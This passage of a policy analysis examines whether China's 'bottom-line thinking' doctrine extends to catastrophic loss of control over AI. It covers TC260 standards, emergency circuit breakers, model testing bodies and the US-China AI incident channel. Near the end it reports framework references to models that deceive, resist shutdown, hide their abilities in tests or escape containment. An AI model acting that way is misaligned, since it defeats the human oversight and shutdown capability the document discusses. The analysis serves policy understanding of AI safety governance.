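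The 2025 guidelines, which a standards body issued specifically for AI emergencies, come closer to that level of detail. According to AI Safety in China, they lay procedural and institutional foundations. But they only briefly mention frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most advanced models may pose. A company that followed the guidelines closely could be ready for a data leak or a burst of illegal content and still have no procedure for a model that resists being shut down.

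Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these provisions on AI, but it imposes no duties on developers. It commits the state to support AI research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision.

The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) for companies that neglect their security duties and cause the worst kinds of damage, such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure. An AI accident could lead to such a fine, but the amount is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and regulators would impose it only after the damage was done.

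China can turn guidance into binding rules quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards the framework would need. Within nine months of that, some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding rules much faster than the United States, where a similar government framework is also only guidance.

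Standards for severe risks are at an earlier stage. TC260's new working group on AI safety first met on 31 March 2026, and AI Safety in China reports that the AI scientist Zhou Bowen used the occasion to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 published its priorities for the year four days later:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature organizations' AI security capabilities are
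- services in which AI imitates a human companion
- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Agents are the most relevant of these to loss of control, because they act on their own for long periods and can operate other software. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the report covers everyday dangers such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but it also recommends limits on how much agents may do by themselves and ways for people to intervene. If TC260 made those two recommendations mandatory, companies would for the first time have a specific duty to ensure that people can stop their agents.

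### Who tests the models

In February 2025, several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, that can represent China at meetings and share research but has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

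One of its members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has more influence over companies. This is the think tank that gave loss of control medium-low priority in November 2025. AI Safety in China credits it with a central role in setting national AI standards, evaluating models and organizing companies' safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed such commitments in December 2024, promising among other things to test their models by trying to make them misbehave. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them would not risk a fine, but it would risk its reputation and its relations with officials.

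Concordia AI tests for more dangerous abilities. On 19 July 2026, it launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, at the same Shanghai conference where Xi had spoken two days earlier. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China, which Concordia also publishes. As a consultancy, Concordia can warn about such results but cannot order anyone to act on them.

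Chinese scientists also study some of the relevant dangers directly. AI Safety in China lists papers from 2025 on measuring the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, making models forget harmful material, and defending models against retraining for harmful purposes.

Researchers who attended the July conference found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This is a serious weakness because the binding rules mostly cover content and services for the public. A laboratory that does only what the law requires will learn much less about whether its underlying model can escape control than about what its chatbot writes. Several people the researchers spoke to partly blamed American limits on computing power, which they said can undermine safety.

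### The dialogue with the United States

Some AI accidents would cross borders, so preparation also depends on whether Beijing and Washington can warn each other. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then no others for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the American team of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign policy officials, and say the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a slightly different account, in which China's foreign ministry led but technical ministries took part.

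The one concrete result of that period came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. The statement is good evidence of a shared fear, but since each side had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, it does little to show that either would make concessions.

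Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not describe what the talks would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a concern about misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws.

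Chinese specialists wanted the talks to go further. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, and suggested joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control in autonomous systems as a subject for cooperation, but said China would not accept rules that Washington had defined alone. These are scholars' views, but they show that an incident channel had support in Beijing before the two governments announced one.

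On 20 September, trade negotiators in New York also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that they talked about sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and accounts of what it achieved on AI differ.

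| Account | Dialogue | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, 25 September | The summit ended without a formal AI agreement | US officials announced plans for one before the leaders met |
| White House, 25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" |
| Chinese government, 26 September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

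*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) gives the institute's account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official accounts. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Kelly and colleagues wrote on the day the visit ended, when the official statements were only just appearing, and because two matching announcements still fall short of a signed agreement. The two official accounts differ only on what to call the technology and whether the next exchange could take place before November. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

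EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides should report, or what either should do after a warning. The channel could open before the governments settle these points, and they may have settled some of them in private. But if officials have to decide during an accident whether it is serious enough to report, they will probably lose time.

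The channel also depends on each government finding out about accidents in its own country. Officials in Beijing could not have warned anyone about the outbreak in Wuhan before local doctors' reports reached them. Requiring Chinese laboratories to report strange AI behaviour quickly, and protecting engineers whose reports turn out to be wrong, would therefore help the United States as much as the channel itself.

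Later steps are harder to follow because most of the details come from Bessent. In a speech on 10 November, he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

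If Bessent is right, the leaders extended the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to all major military action. That could be a real sacrifice for China, whose minister of state security had written two months earlier that faster and more precise algorithms would decide who holds the initiative in war. But Beijing has not confirmed this American account, and Xinhua's readout mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel, only a general call to coordinate against AI's safety risks. Readouts leave out a good deal, so China may have agreed to more than it published.

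It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place separately from the summit. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention an exchange. On 23 November Brookings, the Washington think tank that published *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), was due to discuss how the two countries were advancing the dialogue and the channel. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

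### Scenario, severity, trigger and revision

Chinese specialists have outlined a scenario for a severe AI accident. The framework describes a case in which operators have to stop a system in an emergency. In May 2026 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Both are less specific than Jin Canrong's description of a war over Taiwan or Fudan University's forecast of a COVID-19 wave.

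The framework covers catastrophic risks alongside much more common ones, but Sheehan and Singer think the Party will probably keep putting control of political content first. The framework grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The last factor suits a chatbot with a hundred million users, but it could lead regulators to underrate a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Whether it does will depend largely on how heavily the final standard weighs intelligence against scale. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 began looking for organizations to help draft that standard.

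A circuit breaker is a trigger for engineers to act, not for the state, and the framework leaves the conditions for tripping it to others. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has proposed a "safety valve" that would give the government its own trigger by allowing the State Council to suspend a dangerous technology. Concordia's monitoring already measures models against thresholds, which is one way to define the criteria. Someone with legal authority would have to decide in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

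China does best at revising its guidance. TC260 has updated its framework every year, and version 2.0 responded to changes in AI, especially the spread of open-weight models and of models that reason step by step before answering. This is a clear improvement on zero-COVID, when the leadership discouraged people from questioning the policy. However, advice is much easier to revise than a policy in which officials and companies have a large stake, as they now do in open-weight release.

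### What caution would cost

China has so far sacrificed little for AI safety compared with what it spends on development. Standards committees, voluntary commitments and diplomatic meetings cost little. By contrast, the state set up a 344 billion yuan (about US$47 billion) fund for the semiconductor industry in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in early 2025. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the most advanced American chips they could legally buy, because they were trying to build their own. He thought China was many years behind. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories were coping with the chip shortage, partly by having engineers adapt models to domestic chips.

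Releasing open-weight models conflicts with safety more directly. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open, because companies want people at home and abroad to build on them. Version 2.0 acknowledges that this makes it easier for criminals to train malicious models, and that flaws in one model can spread to everything built on it. It proposes better assessment of how such flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The emergency measures are also inadequate for open models, because a developer cannot stop downloaded copies with one click, and only the people who run them can install a circuit breaker.

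A decision to hold back a valuable model would therefore be much better evidence of worst-case reasoning than another framework. American companies have provided examples. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's work the same month. Both men named dangers they wanted to avoid, though Amodei also worried that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

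GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, may be a Chinese case. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the model had a staged release, in which some users get access before others. Zhipu and other companies had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. If Zhipu held GLM-5.3 back because the model came close to such a limit, it made the kind of sacrifice that this test is meant to detect. But companies also stage releases to ration scarce computing power or to serve paying customers first, so the staging alone does not show that Zhipu feared a catastrophe.

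## Can the doctrine reach catastrophic AI risk? The arguments on each side

China's preparations for severe AI accidents are mostly voluntary measures that take few resources. This record could mean that the leadership has just begun to plan for an AI catastrophe, or that it has only issued warnings and left experts to write guidance. Which reading is right depends partly on what Xi's instructions commit officials to, and on how much outsiders can infer when officials repeat them.

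### The argument for extending the doctrine

The case for applying bottom-line thinking to catastrophic AI risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Xi tells officials to prepare for the worst case in every field they are responsible for.
2. AI is one of those fields.
3. Xi has named loss of control as a danger of AI.
4. Officials should therefore prepare for a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

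The first premise rests on the January 2019 seminar, where Xi made officials responsible for major risks in their own areas. A critic could reply that officials do not have to plan for every conceivable disaster, because a year earlier Xi had told them to concentrate on risks that might interrupt national rejuvenation. But an AI that permanently took power would end national rejuvenation, so it meets Xi's standard as long as officials think it is possible.

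Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, since AI is on the official list of security fields. But an official in charge of AI security could work only on data leaks, foreign chips and political rumours, and never on catastrophic risk. In finance, Xi removed that discretion by naming a systemic crisis as the outcome to prevent. The argument holds only if he has done something similar for AI.

Xi spoke about AI and loss of control to foreigners in Shanghai, which is the obvious objection to the third premise, but he had already given a related instruction at home. On 30 January 2026, he told the Politburo to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and to deal in advance with "new types of risk" such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data. These words appear in the full text of the speech, but the public readout,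 which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) provides in both languages, is less specific and has only "guard against related risks".

Xi also warned Chinese scientists about AI on 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai speech. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

The January instruction still doesn't fully support the argument, because it covers future industries as a whole and Xi wanted regulation that left companies room to grow. "Loss of control" also remains vague. In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech, Arcesati points to an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay seems to define human control broadly enough to include preserving people's judgment and power as AI spreads. By that definition, a society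 that relied on chatbots for its judgment would be losing control even if engineers could switch them all off.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the worst case in AI is a catastrophic loss of control rather than falling behind the United States. Officials who fear both outcomes can still take precautions that cause little delay, such as emergency drills, so the argument supports such precautions much more strongly than it supports holding back a powerful model.

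### Chinese authors who already make the extension

Weng Chunlu, the doctoral student at the Central Party School who warned of an AI "Chernobyl", starts from bottom-line thinking and ends with measures against AI that escapes human control. Weng describes the worst case as a collapse of values, technology and social order after AI breaks free. He wants planners to treat it as certain to happen, not as an event of small probability, because people are bad at predicting how AI will develop. His main proposals for prevention are:

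- **Safety thresholds.** A threshold marks the point beyond which people could no longer control a particular system. A fixed one would be too strict or soon out of date, so engineers should keep adjusting it, using data on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents.
- **Worst-case planning.** Critical systems should have a physical cut-off that works independently of their software, like a relay that trips an electrical circuit. Models that can write code by themselves should undergo monthly audits, and developers should be liable for life for extreme failures. If one region detects an extreme danger, authorities should be able to freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide.
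- **Redundancy.** A city that uses AI to manage its services should keep a basic offline version that can maintain water and power. Developers should offer at least three technically different fallbacks for each point of failure.

These proposals are more specific than most official guidance, and the offline backup would help regardless of what caused the failure. The worldwide freeze is much less realistic, because no international body has the power to order one. Weng also wants an ethical review module that an AI cannot bypass, but nobody yet knows how to build one reliably.

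Treating the worst case as certain makes planners take it seriously, but an expected-value calculation would then justify spending almost as much as the disaster would cost. Weng doesn't propose spending on that scale. He writes that worst-case planning does not restrict technological progress, and so avoids the question of what China should give up.

Liu Yidong, who studies the history of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepts that progress might have to slow. In *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology*, Liu (2024) describes the AI boom and the weak response to it as signs of a "high-risk society". He values bottom-line thinking because it can end indecision when experts disagree.

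Liu set out the reasoning in an earlier article, *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (2020) ("Major risks of science and technology and the crisis of human security"). Liu argues that people who discover a fault in how they develop technology usually carry on while they debate it rather than stop to fix it, so waiting for agreement means continuing. If the pessimists are wrong, the world has only delayed a technology, but if the optimists are wrong, it may lose its last chance to correct the error. Liu concludes that high-risk technologies should slow down or pause while the dispute lasts, since humanity can wait a few decades. He also wants experts to need a licence for research on "strong AI", gene editing or synthetic biology, and to lose it if they break the rules.

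"Merely delayed" understates the harm of waiting, because some people would die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped to discover. A state might also fear that its rivals would not wait. Liu anticipates this second problem and gives nuclear weapons as an example. Every state has a reason to want them, because weak states get bullied, but from humanity's point of view they should not exist. He asks readers to judge dangerous technology from that same point of view. Xi's standard is harm to *national* rejuvenation, so an official who adopted Liu's argument would have to judge AI by its harm to humanity rather than to the nation.

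Neither author explains how to weigh an unlikely catastrophe, so their arguments would give little help to officials who think a runaway AI is possible but unlikely. Weng assumes the catastrophe will happen. Liu believes that dangerous knowledge accumulates until disaster becomes unavoidable, so he dismisses as a platitude the idea that such risks are severe but improbable.

The articles have little official authority. A major national grant on national security law supported Weng's research, so the authorities considered the wider subject worth funding, but that doesn't make his proposals policy. Liu published the 2024 paper in a philosophy journal, and in 2020 he acknowledged that putting innovation first was still the "mainstream ideology". The articles do show that Chinese scholars can publish arguments extending the doctrine to AI catastrophe, and that its vocabulary suits the purpose.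 Using Party language may even make an alarming subject easier to publish.

### The argument for a mobilizing formula

The opposing argument starts from how officials use the phrase:

1. Officials apply bottom-line thinking to almost everything.
2. The phrase does not rank risks.
3. The worst cases on which the state spends most concern foreign rivals and domestic stability.
4. An official's use of the phrase about AI therefore reveals little about preparation for an AI catastrophe.

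One objection to the first premise is that a rule for handling danger ought to apply to many dangers, so wide use does not make the phrase empty. That is true, but wide use does make the phrase poor evidence of a serious plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry would use the phrase about AI 95% of the time if it had a serious plan for a runaway model, and 90% of the time if it had none. An observer who thought a serious plan was 50% likely should raise that only to 51% after hearing the phrase. A drill for shutting down an escaped model would be far more informative. If 30% of ministries with a plan held one and only 3% of those without did, seeing a drill would raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

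A defender of the doctrine can dispute the second premise by citing Xi's January 2018 speech, in which he told officials to concentrate on dangers to the whole system. But he gave them no way to compare such dangers, so regulators can default to their usual priorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Asia Society finding that China has no formal system like the European Union's for classifying AI by risk, and that in practice it puts control of information first.

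Alex Colville makes a detailed case for this scepticism in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), responding to Western analysts, including Sheehan, who saw Chinese and foreign views of AI safety converging. Colville's evidence is a standard that the internet regulator released in March 2025. It requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions for their models and update them at least once a month. It lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A set of sample questions, which one of the bodies behind the standard helped write, treats support for human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the December 2024 safety commitments contributed to the standard, so Colville infers that they understood "AI safety" in much the same way.

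Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave only a stock answer about the government's work to preserve minority cultures. The third named some programmes but added praise for government policy.

This is strong evidence that "AI safety" in Chinese rules often means political control, so outsiders should not assume the phrase reflects the same concerns they have. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because a standard for public chatbots would naturally concentrate on what chatbots write, and a company that censors its model can also test whether the model resists shutdown. Colville also wrote before the release of version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) says discusses catastrophic risks in more depth.

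The third premise relies on spending, which can mislead because chip factories and grain stores cost far more than safety tests. A country could employ several hundred expert testers for a tiny fraction of its semiconductor fund. But that low cost also makes it harder to excuse not funding safety work. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website in the year it began, although its founding document had called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Its member institutions do have staff and money, so they may be doing some of the work without a central budget.

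Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, gives another reason to expect official attention to return to rivals. In a 2023 document, the State Council asked whether human civilization could survive the crises it faced. Gittings found that later commentaries rarely took up that question and mostly repeated familiar themes. An essay in the Party's theory journal named only one specific threat to the world, the behaviour of bullying, "hegemonic" powers. However, Gittings counts AI and climate change as the two existential risks to which China is paying more attention.

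Even if all three premises are true, they support a conclusion only about the phrase. The argument does not show that leaders are indifferent to losing control of AI, and Xi's January instruction on emergency response is separate evidence that they are not. The argument is also compatible with the case for extending the doctrine to catastrophic AI risk, because Xi's instructions could oblige officials to prepare for an AI catastrophe even if their speeches are almost no evidence of whether they are doing so.

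### How outside analysts read the signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, is among the more hopeful readers of Chinese statements on AI. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026 version) collects them as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate on AI. It begins with the Shanghai speech, in which it says Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". It also includes a 2023 speech by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

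Xi's words come close to MIRI's paraphrase, since taking measures against something implies thinking it possible. But the paraphrase gives "loss of control" a specific meaning, and Xi did not define it. The government statements in the July version also come almost entirely from speeches to foreigners and documents written with them in mind. They support MIRI's claim that China is willing to talk, but they provide much less evidence about preparation at home.

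MIRI updated the memo on 13 October, and the new version is better evidence. It replaces the paraphrase with a direct quotation from Xi and adds version 3.0 of the Chinese safety framework, from September 2026. The framework describes AI as showing a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance in case AI development exceeds human control. It lists deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment. This guidance for Chinese companies and regulators is far more specific than anything Xi has said in public.

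The contributors to DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 Politburo session disagreed about how much had changed. Singer was the most hopeful and described the Chinese AI safety movement as a minority that was gaining influence. He noted that Xi had called AI a "global public good", a phrase scientists from several countries had used in a 2024 statement on AI safety. That link is weak, because Chinese diplomats use "public goods" for many kinds of foreign aid. Wagner and Zhou thought Xi had amplified existing policy without redirecting it. Toner saw little new in the text, and Triolo thought the leadership's existential fear was of falling behind. Their two readings fit the formula argument better.

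By July 2026 the discussion had turned to motive. Lu saw a real change of posture. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, presented the conference as China's bid to lead AI governance, which is compatible with Lu's reading.

### A formula that acquires content

A third view, between these two, is that a phrase can mean very little until an accident or an order from the top leads officials to act on it. "Grey rhino" was only a metaphor borrowed from a journalist until the leadership made financial risk a priority in 2017 and regulators shut thousands of lenders. A disease like SARS was only one item on Xi's list of risks until the outbreak in Wuhan. Officials then spent almost three years trying to suppress COVID-19.

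If AI follows this pattern, officials could suddenly have to control dangerous models. They would need ready-made measures, and could take them from today's advisory documents, such as the safety framework or articles like Weng's.

Accidents abroad partly test whether the doctrine can reach catastrophic AI risk. They seem to have influenced version 3.0 of the framework, but don't seem to have led to binding duties for Chinese laboratories.

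Technical progress could have a similar effect without an accident. Lu thinks decision-makers considered it enough to regulate how people used AI only while Chinese models lagged. Public pressure is a less likely source of change. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that the debate is quiet because of state control, not public consent.

This middle position is hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain any inaction by saying the trigger has not occurred yet. It is also a poor basis for policy, because the first accident could be a permanent loss of control.

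### What each view predicts

The three views differ most clearly on what officials should do before a serious accident in China and on how long any response should last.

| Situation | The doctrine covers AI catastrophe | The phrase is a mobilizing formula | The formula needs a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious accident in China yet | Mandatory tests and shutdown drills for the most capable models | Campaigns against visible misuse, and more repetition of Xi's words | Expert plans that companies can ignore |
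| A serious accident in China | Officials carry out and adjust plans they have already rehearsed | A short, harsh campaign, then a return to content and growth | Advice quickly becomes binding and stays in force |
| A valuable model that might escape control | Developers or regulators hold it back | They hold it back only for political, commercial or security reasons | They release it, unless an accident or order has come first |
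| A direct order from Xi on runaway AI | Faster work on existing plans | Study sessions, slogans and targets that are easy to count | New duties, a budget and an office in charge |

So far, the lack of binding duties counts against the first view, at least as a description of what officials are doing. The other two are hard to tell apart before an accident, because under either one we would expect many statements and few obligations. Xi's January instruction allows an earlier test. If he meant it as an order, ministries should by now be assigning responsibility for emergency response to AI that gets out of control, and some of that work should eventually become public.

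More regulation alone would not show which of the three views is right. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the July 2026 DigiChina forum, expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release, but such rules are consistent with all three views. It matters more whether regulators test for deception and resistance to shutdown or mainly for forbidden content. Limits on open models would be just as ambiguous. Arcesati noted media reports that China might restrict foreign access to them, but could not tell whether officials feared uncontrollable AI or the loss of valuable technology.

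Rules for models that companies use only internally would be more revealing. Such models produce no public complaints and no illegal posts for officials to delete, so officials who only wanted results to report would have little reason to inspect them.
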